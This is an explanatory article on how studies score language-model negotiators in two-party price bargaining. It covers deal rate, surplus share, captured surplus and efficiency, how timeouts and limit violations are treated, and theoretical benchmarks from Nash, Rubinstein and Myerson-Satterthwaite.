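# Measuring deal rate and surplus share for language-model negotiators in two-party bargaining

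## Price bargaining between two language models

In bilateral price bargaining, one buyer and one seller negotiate the price of an item. Each has a price limit that the other cannot see, and they exchange offers until one of them accepts or gives up. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s, and more recently researchers have used large language models as both buyer and seller. Companies have a practical interest in the results. Walmart, for example, already uses agents from the software firm Pactum to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). If a supplier also delegates its side, two models negotiate with each other.

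### Limits, gains and the alternative to a deal

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a used laptop. The buyer will pay at most $1,200 and the seller will accept no less than $900. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The range from $900 to $1,200 is the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, and any price in it leaves both sides at least as well off as no sale. The width of the zone, $300, is the surplus, the total gain from a deal.

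The price only determines how the two sides split the surplus. In the example they agree on $1,050, so the buyer pays $150 less than its maximum and the seller receives $150 more than its minimum. At $1,150 the buyer would gain $50 and the seller $250, and the total would still be $300. At $1,250 the buyer would lose $50. Accepting such a price is a limit violation. Bergemann and colleagues assign it a utility of minus infinity in their formal definition of the game, which implies that a competent negotiator never does it.

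A negotiator's reservation price usually comes from what it could do instead of making the deal, which economists call the outside option. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates this with a kilogram of rice. A buyer who can get the rice on the open market for $2.00 has no reason to pay anyone more, and a seller who can sell it there for $1.00 has no reason to take less. Similarly, the laptop buyer's $1,200 could be the price of an identical machine at a nearby shop. Buying it there would bring the buyer no gain relative to $1,200, so the value of walking away is zero.

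Most tests set the payoff for leaving without a deal at zero for both sides. This payoff is just a number in the model's instructions, with no actual shop to go to instead. Liang and Xu chose zero deliberately, to study bargaining without also having to consider whether a threat to leave is believable. This makes the task simpler than most real purchases, where a buyer who leaves may find something better next week, or nothing at all.

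A scenario with a ZOPA is feasible. If the buyer's reservation price is below the seller's, there is no ZOPA and the scenario is infeasible. Any price would leave at least one side worse off, so the right result is no deal. Researchers decide how often this happens when they choose the reservation prices. Bergemann and colleagues draw them at random around an item's past market prices, which makes roughly 65 percent of scenarios feasible and 35 percent infeasible. (The laptop example does not follow this rule, which would put the seller's reservation price between $480 and $720 for a past low of $800.) Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave the buyer one of five budgets for each product, the lowest of them 20 percent below the seller's wholesale cost. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew the seller's reservation price from the lower half of a price band and the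 buyer's from the upper half. A deal is therefore always possible, so their test cannot measure whether a model walks away when it should.

### One negotiation, move by move

Before the first offer, each model receives written instructions that its counterpart never sees. In Bergemann and colleagues' environment, these include the model's role, its reservation price, the formula for its gain, a description of the item and the commands it may use. They also include advice to open with an aggressive price, make smaller and smaller concessions as the limit approaches, and leave if it can't get a good deal. A separate rule requires the model to calculate its gain before accepting any offer.

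Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, wanted to give their model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, much lighter instructions. But in early runs the model sometimes treated its reservation price as a target and compromised on it, so they repeated several times in the instructions that the price was absolute. A score in one of these tests therefore measures a model with a particular set of instructions, and the same model might bargain quite differently with others.

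Both models negotiating over the laptop receive its description, its past prices (a high of $1,500 and a low of $800), and every offer and message so far. Neither is told the other's reservation price or whether a ZOPA exists. On each turn, a model first writes private reasoning, which the simulator hides from the other model, and then issues up to three commands. The seller posts an opening price, the buyer responds, and they continue taking turns in what economists call an alternating-offer game. The game ends when one side accepts the other's latest offer, when one side quits, or after ten rounds.

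The laptop seller opens at $1,400, which is $200 above what the buyer can pay. The buyer replies that this is too much for a used laptop and offers $950. That offer is inside the ZOPA and would gain the seller $50, but the seller falsely says it can't go that low and asks for $1,150. Accepting would gain the buyer $50, but the buyer counters with $1,050, and the seller accepts. Each side refused one profitable offer in the hope of a better one, and each refusal put the whole $300 surplus at risk because the other side could have quit.

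Bergemann and colleagues also give an infeasible version of this example, with the same laptop but reservation prices of $850 for the buyer and $1,100 for the seller. The seller asks for $1,300 and the buyer offers $800. Each then states its true reservation price in a message, and the buyer quits. Quitting is correct because a sale at any price would produce a combined loss of $250. At $975, for example, each side would lose $125.

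| | Feasible scenario | Infeasible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's reservation price | $1,200 | $850 |
| Seller's reservation price | $900 | $1,100 |
| ZOPA | $900 to $1,200 | none |
| Seller's opening offer | $1,400 | $1,300 |
| Buyer's first offer | $950 | $800 |
| Ending | seller accepts $1,050 | buyer quits |
| Gain for each side | $150 | $0 |

The two openings look much alike. A buyer who has seen a first demand of $1,300 or $1,400 cannot tell from that number whether the seller would settle for $900 or has to hold out for $1,100. The seller's messages are weak evidence, because a seller who can go lower has an incentive to deny it. A negotiator can therefore hold out for too much or concede too much. The sample transcripts of Deng and colleagues contain an example of each error, and in both the buyer's reservation price was $1,100 and the seller's was $1,000. In one negotiation the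 seller refused $1,000 and then $1,050 and asked for $1,200. The buyer ended the conversation, so neither side got any of the $100 surplus. In the other the buyer accepted $1,200, a limit violation, and noted privately that the price was close to its maximum. Deng and colleagues describe violations of this kind as very rare. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is also far behind the models of late 2026, so the transcripts illustrate the two errors but are little evidence of how often current models make them.

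### Telling an offer from talk

All of this requires knowing what the two sides offered and whether they agreed, which is surprisingly hard to tell in ordinary conversation. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price in free text might be a binding offer, a hypothetical suggestion or a reference to the market. Suppose the laptop buyer had written that a similar machine sold for $1,000 last week and asked whether the seller might consider $1,050 for payment today. The $1,000 refers to another laptop, but the $1,050 could be either an offer or a question that doesn't commit the buyer to anything.

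Real dialogues contain many prices that are not proposals. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, collected 6,682 negotiations between people over items from the classified-ads site Craigslist. In one, a buyer calls the seller's listing price of $275 a little high for a ten-year-old television and suggests $150 in the same message. Only the $150 is a proposal. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, studied people bargaining over a house and quote a buyer who mentions a smaller place nearby at $213,000 only as a comparison. They had two trained assistants label every such move. On the 24 transcripts that both assistants read, their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good for this sort of labelling but leaves room for dispute. Hand labelling is also slow, which matters for a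 study as large as that of Bergemann and colleagues, who ran 15,000 negotiations.

Software can do the reading instead, but this adds a new source of error. Zhu and colleagues let their models talk freely and used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to extract the latest price in every round and judge whether the buyer had accepted, refused or was still bargaining. They recorded the price in the round of acceptance as the deal price. If GPT-4o mistakes a remark for an acceptance, the records show a sale that never took place.

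Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, checked how much such errors matter in a task where two models divide units of goods and set no price. Their keyword-matching program flagged 3 of 30 free-form negotiations as failures. When they read the three by hand, they found that two were real agreements the program had missed. In the third, a model had proposed terms and "accepted" them in the same turn. Correcting the two missed agreements raised the success rate from 90 to about 97 percent. Thirty negotiations is a small sample, but seven points is as large as many of the differences between models that researchers want to measure.

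Deng and colleagues nearly eliminated talk by letting their models send only an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer or a notice that the conversation was over. This makes scoring easy but changes the bargaining under study, because talk affects results. People in the house experiment reached agreement 97.2 percent of the time when they could speak and 90.0 percent when they could only type numbers, at almost the same average price. When Liang and Xu removed the text channel from negotiations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

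The better solution lets the models exchange messages but makes those messages non-binding. Bergemann and colleagues do this with separate commands. One makes an offer at a stated price, which stays pending until the counterpart responds. Another accepts or rejects the pending offer, and acceptance ends the negotiation at that price. A third sends a message, which can contain anything and has no direct effect on the state of the negotiation. Other commands let a model look up past prices, wait for the counterpart or quit. In the laptop example, the seller's remark about not being able to go that low is a message, and the $1,150 that follows is an offer. A program can determine the result from the last offer and the reply to it, without interpreting the messages.

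Other researchers use variations on the same idea. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every turn consists of a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price and a separate message, and neither side may take back a concession. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) presents AgenticPay, a marketplace simulation in which each message must include a small contract record, and a deal becomes final only when the buyer's and seller's records are compatible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use no acceptance step. The buyer and seller name prices simultaneously in each of up to six rounds, and once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, a sale follows automatically at the midpoint. For example, if a laptop buyer names $1,100 and the seller names $1,000, they trade at $1,050. Because this is a different game from taking turns, comparing scores across studies requires caution.

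Separate commands don't remove every problem. Since messages aren't binding, two models that agree in their messages but never issue the acceptance command have no deal, so a bargaining test partly measures whether a model can use the interface. A model can also enter the wrong number in the right field. Liang and Xu's models negotiated a quantity and a total payment, and in four contracts OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit instead of the total. The researchers corrected these by hand, with almost no effect on their averages. A formal offer may also leave out part of the bargain. In He and colleagues' example, a television sold for $225 with free delivery, but the binding offer recorded only the $225.

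### Why one number is not enough

When offers are binding, the result of a negotiation is whether the parties agreed and at what price, which is how Deng and colleagues describe it. There is no price without a deal, but failing to reach a deal is not always a mistake. The buyer in the infeasible laptop case did nothing wrong by quitting, whereas the two Gemini models that broke off with $100 still to share both failed.

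An average over agreed prices leaves out both cases, and it can make a stubborn negotiator look better than it is. A seller with a reservation price of $900 might insist on $1,190 for the laptop and make a deal in one negotiation out of ten. Its average agreed price is $290 above the reservation price, but its average gain per negotiation is $29. A seller who settles at $1,050 every time gains $150 per negotiation. Researchers therefore report both how often negotiations end in a deal and how the two sides divide the surplus when they do.

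## Definitions of deal rate and surplus share

Deal rate and surplus share are both simple fractions, but researchers differ on which negotiations to include in each denominator. In the formulas below, b is the buyer's reservation price, s is the seller's, and p is the price they agree on.

### Counting deals

A test with both feasible and infeasible scenarios needs two deal rates:

feasible deal rate = (feasible scenarios that end in a deal) / (all feasible scenarios)

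infeasible deal rate = (infeasible scenarios that end in a deal) / (all infeasible scenarios)

A good negotiator has a feasible deal rate near 100 percent and an infeasible deal rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues, who ran 13 models against a programmed counterpart in May 2026, call the infeasible deal rate the "false agreement rate". From here on, "deal rate" alone means the feasible deal rate.

Pooling feasible and infeasible scenarios gives a deal rate that is hard to interpret. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, each pair of models faced 400 feasible and 200 infeasible scenarios. A pair that made a deal in every feasible scenario and no infeasible one would have a pooled deal rate of 66.7 percent, while a pair that agreed to everything would have 100 percent. Suppose one pair makes deals in 90 percent of the feasible scenarios and 10 percent of the infeasible ones, and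 another in 80 percent and 30 percent. Both make 380 deals out of 600, or 63.3 percent, although the second pair makes three times as many harmful deals. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two rates separately.

Even a separate infeasible deal rate doesn't identify which party made the mistake. In the infeasible laptop case, where the buyer's limit is $850 and the seller's is $1,100, the buyer would gain $50 from a sale at $800 and the seller would lose $300, so only the seller would have violated its limit. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer in the tournament, published in April 2026, the sellers accepted a loss in 5.0 percent of infeasible scenarios and o3 did so in 0.1 percent.

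Zhang and colleagues use a counterpart program that never trades beyond its own limit, so any deal in an infeasible scenario is the tested model's mistake. A low deal rate in these scenarios can still make the model look better than it is, because the counterpart may have walked away first or the rounds may have run out. Zhang and colleagues therefore also record how often the model itself ended an infeasible negotiation.

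### Dividing the surplus

In a single deal, each side's surplus share is its gain divided by the total gain:

buyer's surplus share = (b − p) / (b − s)

seller's surplus share = (p − s) / (b − s)

In the feasible laptop case, a price of $1,050 gives each side 50 percent of the surplus, while $1,150 gives the buyer 16.7 percent and the seller 83.3 percent. The shares always sum to 100 percent because the two gains add up to the whole surplus. A model's surplus share in a test is the average of the model's share over its completed deals in feasible scenarios.

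Deng and colleagues express the same split as a distance from the midpoint between the two limits, which they call the fair price:

normalised price bias = (p − midpoint) / (b − s) = seller's surplus share − 1/2

A bias of zero means an equal split, +0.5 means the seller gets everything, and −0.5 means the buyer does. The laptop sale at $1,150 has a bias of +0.33. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in July 2024, they report an average bias of about 8.7 percent, or a seller's surplus share of 58.7 percent. They also describe this as prices lying within 8.7 percent of the fair price, which is a different quantity. With limits of $1,000 and $1,100, 8.7 percent of the surplus is $8.70, whereas 8.7 percent of the fair price is about $91. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use a similar signed measure, "seller advantage", which is also zero at an equal split.

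The average bias can be near zero when most deals split the surplus unevenly. A seller who takes 90 percent of the surplus in half its deals and 10 percent in the other half has an average bias of zero.

All of these formulas fail when the two reservation prices are equal, because they divide by a surplus of zero. Deng and colleagues tested 100 combinations of reservation prices, and in ten of them the two prices were equal. Trading at that price harms neither party. Such a case counts as feasible under Bergemann and colleagues' definition, but Zhang and colleagues require a surplus above zero.

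Very narrow zones are almost as awkward, because a few dollars can change the share greatly. In the Gemini transcript where a buyer with a limit of $1,100 paid $1,200, the seller's limit was $1,000, so the buyer's surplus share is −100 percent and the seller's is 200 percent. Averaging this deal with two in which the buyer kept half the surplus gives the buyer a mean share of zero.

### Captured surplus

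Surplus share leaves out every negotiation that failed. Captured surplus includes the failures in feasible scenarios and gives each of them a value of zero:

captured surplus = (sum of surplus shares over completed deals) / (number of feasible scenarios)

Suppose there are N feasible scenarios and D of them end in a deal, and the surplus shares in those D deals add up to T. The deal rate is D/N and the surplus share is T/D. Multiplying them cancels D and leaves T/N, which is the captured surplus:

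captured surplus = deal rate × surplus share

This is arithmetic and assumes nothing about how the negotiators behave. The one exception is a model that makes no deals, because its captured surplus is zero but its surplus share would be zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues report the share as undefined in that case. They also recommend giving the number of deals behind any average share, because a share based on three deals is very unreliable.

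Their own results can serve as a check on the formula:

| Model | Deal rate | Surplus share | Captured surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The products match to within rounding. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, got better prices than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but closed fewer deals, and it finished 0.8 points behind. That gap is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, so the two are effectively tied. All four models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

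The buyer's and seller's surplus shares sum to one, so they leave out any value that neither side received. Multiplying each share by the deal rate gives that side's captured surplus. The two captured surpluses sum to the deal rate, and the shortfall from 100 percent is this lost value.

If two pairs of models always split the surplus evenly, but the first closes every deal and the second closes half, every model has a surplus share of 50 percent. That figure doesn't show that the second pair has lost half of the available value. Captured surplus reflects the loss, since it is 50 percent for each model in the first pair and 25 percent for each model in the second.

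In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, buyers kept 37.1 percent of the surplus in completed deals and sellers kept 62.9 percent, averaged over five models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3). These shares would sum to 100 percent at any deal rate. The average deal rate was 93.9 percent, so about 6 percent of feasible negotiations ended with no surplus for either side.

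### When a tougher bargainer comes out ahead

Suppose two models, A and B, each play the laptop buyer in ten feasible scenarios with a surplus of $300. A closes all ten deals at $1,080 and keeps 40 percent of the surplus in each. B refuses to pay more than $1,020, so it closes only six deals, all at that price, and keeps 60 percent of the surplus in each. B has the higher surplus share, but A has the higher captured surplus, with 40 percent of the total available across all ten scenarios compared with 36 percent for B.

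B's break-even deal rate is the rate at which it would capture as much as A:

break-even deal rate = A's captured surplus / B's surplus share = 40% / 60% = 66.7%

B can't close two-thirds of a deal, so the ranking turns between six deals and seven.

| | A, ten deals | B, six deals | B, seven deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Surplus share | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Captured surplus | 40% | 36% | 42% |
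| Counterparts' captured surplus | 60% | 24% | 28% |
| Surplus lost | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Own gain, out of $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,080 | $1,260 |

In this example, one negotiation out of ten decides which model is better, so there is good reason to distrust rankings from small samples. The calculation also assumes that B's 60 percent is representative, but that figure comes only from scenarios that B closed, which may have been easier than the rest. For the published results above, the calculation gives GLM-5.1 a break-even deal rate of 96.3 percent against Claude Opus 4.6, just above the 95.1 percent that GLM-5.1 achieved.

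With seven deals, B earns the party it represents $60 more than A would, but the two sides together gain $900 less. Captured surplus measures only one side's gain, so a marketplace operator who cares about total trade would want a different measure.

### Measuring in money

Captured surplus gives every feasible scenario the same weight, whether the surplus is $30 or $3,000. Money-weighted capture adds up dollars instead:

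money-weighted capture = (one side's total gain) / (total surplus in all feasible scenarios)

A buyer who gains $30 from a surplus of $60 and then fails to close a deal with a surplus of $300 has a captured surplus of 25 percent, the average of 50 percent and zero. Its money-weighted capture is $30 out of $360, or 8.3 percent. The two measures agree when every scenario has the same surplus, but otherwise they can rank two negotiators differently.

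Joint efficiency uses the same denominator but counts both sides' gains:

joint efficiency = (total gain of both sides) / (total surplus in all feasible scenarios)

The price drops out of this formula because whatever one side loses on price, the other side gains. If every scenario has the same surplus and all deals are in feasible scenarios, joint efficiency is equal to the deal rate. If surpluses differ, it is a deal rate in which a large missed deal counts for more than a small one. This gives a money version of the earlier formula:

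money-weighted capture = joint efficiency × (one side's total gain / total surplus in completed deals)

The two sides' money-weighted captures therefore sum to joint efficiency, just as their captured surpluses sum to the deal rate.

Deng and colleagues report both quantities for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The models made a deal in about 91.8 percent of feasible conversations and realised 92.7 percent of the available gains. Since the second figure is higher, the feasible conversations that failed must have had slightly smaller available gains than average.

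Unlike the definition above, their formula also penalizes deals in infeasible scenarios, because it sums over every scenario. A sale between a buyer with a limit of $1,100 and a seller with a limit of $1,300 subtracts $200 from the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. The models made deals in roughly 5 percent of infeasible conversations, so efficiency computed on feasible scenarios alone would be somewhat higher. However, joint efficiency does not penalize limit violations in feasible scenarios. The $1,200 sale that cost one Gemini buyer $100 counts as a complete success, since the two sides' gains still sum to the full surplus.

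When the parties negotiate over more than price, a deal can also waste part of the surplus. Liang and Xu, whose models also negotiate a quantity, measure efficiency by comparing the gain from a deal with the first-best surplus, the largest total gain any contract could have produced. A contract for the wrong quantity counts fully toward the agreement rate but only partly toward efficiency. They also report a version of efficiency that discounts the gain for each round of delay.

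### Timeouts and unreadable replies

Some negotiations end without either side deciding anything, because the rounds run out or a model sends a reply that the software can't read. Zhang and colleagues treat reaching the round limit as no deal, with a gain of zero, as do Miceli-Barone and colleagues.

Dropping timeouts and unreadable replies, instead of counting them as no deal, can change the results considerably. Suppose 100 feasible negotiations produce 80 deals, 10 walk-aways and 10 timeouts or unreadable replies. The deal rate is 80 percent if the last ten count as no deal, and 88.9 percent (80 out of 90) if they are dropped. If the surplus share is 50 percent, dropping them raises captured surplus from 40 to 44.4 percent, even though the model bargained the same way.

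Dropping timeouts rewards a model that stalls until the rounds run out. Bergemann and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained small models to bargain. At the start of training, about 3.2 percent of negotiations grew too long for the model's context, the amount of text it could process at once. Discarding them would have biased the training data towards short negotiations, so the researchers recorded each as a decision to quit, with a reward of zero.

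Rerunning a negotiation after a server failure at the company hosting the model seems reasonable, because the failure has nothing to do with bargaining. An unreadable reply is the model's own failure and belongs in its score. In a test between two models, though, it also lowers the deal rate of the counterpart, which didn't cause the failure. If researchers publish the number of timeouts and unreadable replies, readers can at least recalculate the rate under either rule.

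In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a model has a longer task: it runs online shops for a simulated year and haggles with suppliers, roughly a quarter of whom turn fraudulent. The benchmark measures bargaining only on concluded sessions with honest suppliers. It records the deal rate alongside the surplus share so that a model can't look good by taking one excellent deal and abandoning the rest.

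### Deals beyond a limit

Limit violations are harder to handle because they are deals, though bad ones. Bergemann and colleagues include them in the deal rate but average surplus share only over deals that respect both limits. Their formal definition gives a violation a utility of minus infinity, so including even one would make the whole average minus infinity. But because the two measures now cover different sets of deals, their product no longer exactly equals the captured surplus.

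For example, suppose 100 feasible negotiations produce 90 deals. In 85 of them the two sides split a $300 surplus evenly, and in the other five the buyer pays $30 more than its limit. There are at least three ways to calculate the result:

| Treatment of the five violations | Buyer | Seller | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the deal rate, out of the surplus share | 45.0% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Same as no deal | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85.0% |
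| At their actual gain or loss | 42.0% | 48.0% | 90.0% |

Using the actual gain or loss is the best of these options because it keeps the product formula exact and counts the loss against the side that made the mistake. Zhang et al. and Fan et al. both do this, so an overpriced purchase lowers the average instead of being left out.

Counting violations as no deal makes very little difference for most of the tournament models. DeepSeek-V3 as seller had the most violations in feasible scenarios, and its score would fall from 45.7 to about 45.1 percent. The difference is larger for weaker models. When the small open model Qwen3-8B, before any bargaining training, sold to GPT-4.1, 80 percent of feasible negotiations ended in a deal, including 4 percent that ended in a deal beyond one party's limit. The product of its deal rate and surplus share is 26.0 percent if those violations count as deals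 and 24.7 percent if they don't.

### When walking away is worth something

So far, leaving without a deal has been worth zero. But if the laptop is worth $1,200 to the buyer and another shop sells the same machine for $1,100, the buyer can walk away and still gain $100. The buyer should then pay this seller no more than $1,100, so the surplus is $200 rather than $300. At a price of $1,050, the buyer gets $50 of that surplus, a share of 25 percent, compared with 50 percent at the same price without the other shop.

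The failures also need a different value. If r is the deal rate, g is the average gain from a deal and o is the value of the outside option, then:

average gain = r × g + (1 − r) × o = o + r × (g − o)

With a deal rate of 60 percent, a gain of $150 per deal and an outside option worth $100, the buyer's average gain is $130. Multiplying 60 percent by $150 gives only $90 because it leaves out what the buyer earns at the other shop when there is no deal. The product formula works only for the gain beyond the outside option, which is $50 per deal in this example.

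Zhang and colleagues include an outside option in a commercial version of their test. A merchant buys n units at price p, resells each for v, and pays a handling cost c per unit and a fixed overhead h. A deal earns n(v − p − c) − h, and walking away earns o. Setting the two equal gives the highest price the merchant should accept:

reservation price = v − c − (h + o) / n

For a buyer of ten units with a resale value of $100 per unit, a handling cost of $10 per unit, a total overhead of $50 and an outside option worth $100, the limit is $75 per unit. Leaving out the outside option would raise the limit to $85 and make a purchase at $80 seem worthwhile, even though walking away earns $50 more.

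The score for this version is regret, which is one minus the merchant's total profit divided by the best feasible total. Claude Opus 4.6 had a regret of 29 percent, so it earned 71 percent of the best feasible total, while GPT-4o-mini earned 20 percent. These figures are money-weighted and include income from walking away, so they are not directly comparable with the captured surplus in the main test, which was 69.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

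### Averages and combined scores

Researchers often average a model's deal rate and surplus share over several counterparts before multiplying the two. This introduces an error, because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. Suppose a buyer closes ten out of ten deals with one counterpart at a surplus share of 20 percent, and five out of ten with another at 80 percent. Its average deal rate is 75 percent. Its average share is 50 percent, which gives the five deals the same total weight as the ten. Multiplying these averages gives a captured surplus of 37.5 percent, but the shares from the 15 deals add up to 6, which is 30 percent of the 20 scenarios.

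Bergemann and colleagues rank their models by the product of deal rate and surplus share, after averaging each measure over five counterparts. Multiplying within each pairing before averaging would make little difference, because the deal rates are all high and fairly similar. DeepSeek-V3's buyer score would rise from 33.1 to 33.4 percent, and the other buyers' scores would change by less.

Adding the two measures is a much bigger mistake. Under a simple average of deal rate and surplus share, laptop buyer A scores 70 percent and B, with seven deals, scores 65 percent, even though B captures more of the surplus. A buyer who closes one deal in ten at a 95 percent share would score 52.5 percent while capturing 9.5 percent of the surplus. A buyer who closes five in ten at an even split would score lower, at 50 percent, while capturing 25 percent of the surplus.

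Adding deal rate and surplus share is a poor way to score a model because a high surplus share gets full credit even when the model almost never makes a deal. If we multiply them instead, an extra point of either one adds more to the score when the other is higher.

Training requires a reward for every negotiation, and that reward is often a sum of scores. Bergemann and colleagues add the surplus share from a deal, worth up to 1 point, to three scores for readable replies, working commands and consistent offers, worth up to 0.5 points each. A model that gets full marks on those three scores but quits every negotiation therefore receives 1.5 of the 2.5 available points while capturing no surplus.

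## What perfectly rational bargainers would score

To judge a deal rate of 90 percent or a surplus share of 45 percent, we need to know what a perfect negotiator could have achieved in the same test. Economists have worked this out for idealised bargainers, who always act in their own interest and expect the other side to do the same. Every feasible scenario should end in a deal if the two sides know each other's reservation prices, but if they don't, some feasible deals will usually fail even though neither side makes a mistake.

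### Dividing a surplus that both sides can see

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. He listed properties that a reasonable agreement should have, rather than modelling offers and counteroffers. For instance, no other agreement should be better for both, and bargainers in identical positions should get the same. The only agreement with all of these properties is the one that maximises the product of the two gains. In the laptop example the surplus is $300, so if the buyer gains g, the seller gains 300 − g. The product g × (300 − g) is largest at g = 150, which gives a price of $1,050 and a surplus share of 50 percent for each side.

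*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models bargaining as a sequence of offers. Two players take turns proposing a division, with no limit on the number of rounds, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now.

Let d1 and d2 be the discount factors of the first and second proposer. Let x be the share that the first keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second would keep when proposing. The second player could refuse and get y one round later, so it accepts anything worth at least d2 × y today. The first player has no reason to offer more than that, so x = 1 − d2 × y. The same reasoning one round later gives y = 1 − d1 × x, and solving the two equations gives

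first proposer's surplus share = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

If the laptop seller opens and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the seller gets 52.6 percent of the surplus and the price is about $1,058. If the buyer is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the seller gets 71.4 percent and the price rises to about $1,114. The advantage of going first disappears as two equally patient players become more patient, which leaves Nash's equal split, according to lecture notes from NYU. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting. In that case, an opening player with the lower cost takes the whole surplus, while one with the higher cost keeps only an amount equal to the other player's cost per round.

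Under either theory the deal rate is 100 percent, and Rubinstein's players agree on the first offer. His formula does not fit every test, however. If delay doesn't make a deal worth less to either side, both discount factors are 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If both sides also know which round is last, whoever makes the final offer can in theory demand almost all of the surplus.

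### Private limits and the incentive to misstate them

Both of these benchmarks require the two reservation prices, but in most tests of language models each side knows only its own. Having both sides state their limits and trade at the midpoint would not reliably solve this, because each can gain by misstating its limit. If the laptop seller truthfully states $900, a buyer with a limit of $1,200 can state $1,000 and pay $950 instead of $1,050. The seller has the same incentive to overstate. If the buyer states $1,000 and the seller states $1,100, they make no deal and lose the $300 surplus.

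The equal split is not a target under private information, because a model can't calculate the midpoint without knowing the other side's limit, and revealing its own limit to help find the midpoint gives the counterpart an advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare prices with Nash's solution but describe it as a reference point, not as the equilibrium of their game. When a model doesn't know the other side's limit, they also calculate an "expected" version that replaces that limit with the middle of the range it is drawn from. Deng and colleagues use Rubinstein's formula only for negotiations in which both models know both limits. They note that without this knowledge, or at least probabilities for the other side's limit, the negotiation is not a well-defined game and so has no single best strategy in theory to compare a model with.

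### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Better rules cannot solve the problem of misstated limits, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single item, under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own reservation price but not the other's.
- The two reservation prices are independent random numbers, and each can fall anywhere within a range.
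- The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be possible.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money, and either can stay out if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money to the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade in every feasible scenario and no others. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

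The theorem applies to any set of bargaining rules because of the revelation principle. A mediator could ask each side for its limit in confidence and then play that side's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator would then play the strategy for a different limit, which is no better for that side than its own equilibrium strategy. Every equilibrium of every bargaining game therefore has an equivalent in which both sides report honestly, so it is enough to study those. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the theorem also implicitly assumes that neither side can prove its limit to the other. This holds in the usual tests of language models, where a model can state any limit in a message.

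The basic difficulty is that buyers who can pay more can imitate buyers who can't. To sell to every buyer who can pay more than $900, the laptop seller would have to accept about $910 from a buyer whose limit is $910. A buyer with a limit of $1,200 could then make the same offers and excuses and also pay $910. The seller can discourage this by sometimes refusing low offers, but then it loses sales to buyers who can't pay more. Buyers have the same problem with sellers who exaggerate their costs.

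Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, explain the theorem by calculating the subsidy needed to get both sides to state their limits truthfully. Suppose that whenever the buyer's stated limit is higher than the seller's, the buyer pays the seller's stated limit and the seller receives the buyer's. Each side's statement affects whether a sale takes place but not the price that side pays or receives, so neither can gain by lying. In the laptop example, the buyer pays $900 and the seller receives $1,200. Each side gains $300, but the sale creates only $300 of surplus in total, so somebody else has to provide the other $300.

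An organiser could try to recover this money with an entry fee, but the fee can't be more than the least promising buyer and seller would pay to take part. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a buyer whose limit is 0 and a seller whose limit is 1 expect to gain nothing, so the fee has to be zero. The required subsidy then averages 1/6 per negotiation, which equals the average surplus when infeasible scenarios count as zero. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other procedure achieves every worthwhile trade with a smaller subsidy.

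### Tests that fall outside the theorem

When the seller's highest possible limit is no higher than the buyer's lowest, a single fixed price can close every deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00, so both sides can always accept $2.10. The models they tested in 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) made deals in 97.5 to 100 percent of negotiations. Perfectly rational bargainers could have reached 100 percent, so these results don't conflict with the theorem.

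The theorem also assumes that the limits can fall anywhere in their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both sides are willing achieves every worthwhile deal. The theorem doesn't formally cover a test that picks limits from a short list, like the five buyer budgets per product that Zhu and colleagues used. That alone doesn't guarantee that a deal rate of 100 percent is attainable in such a test.

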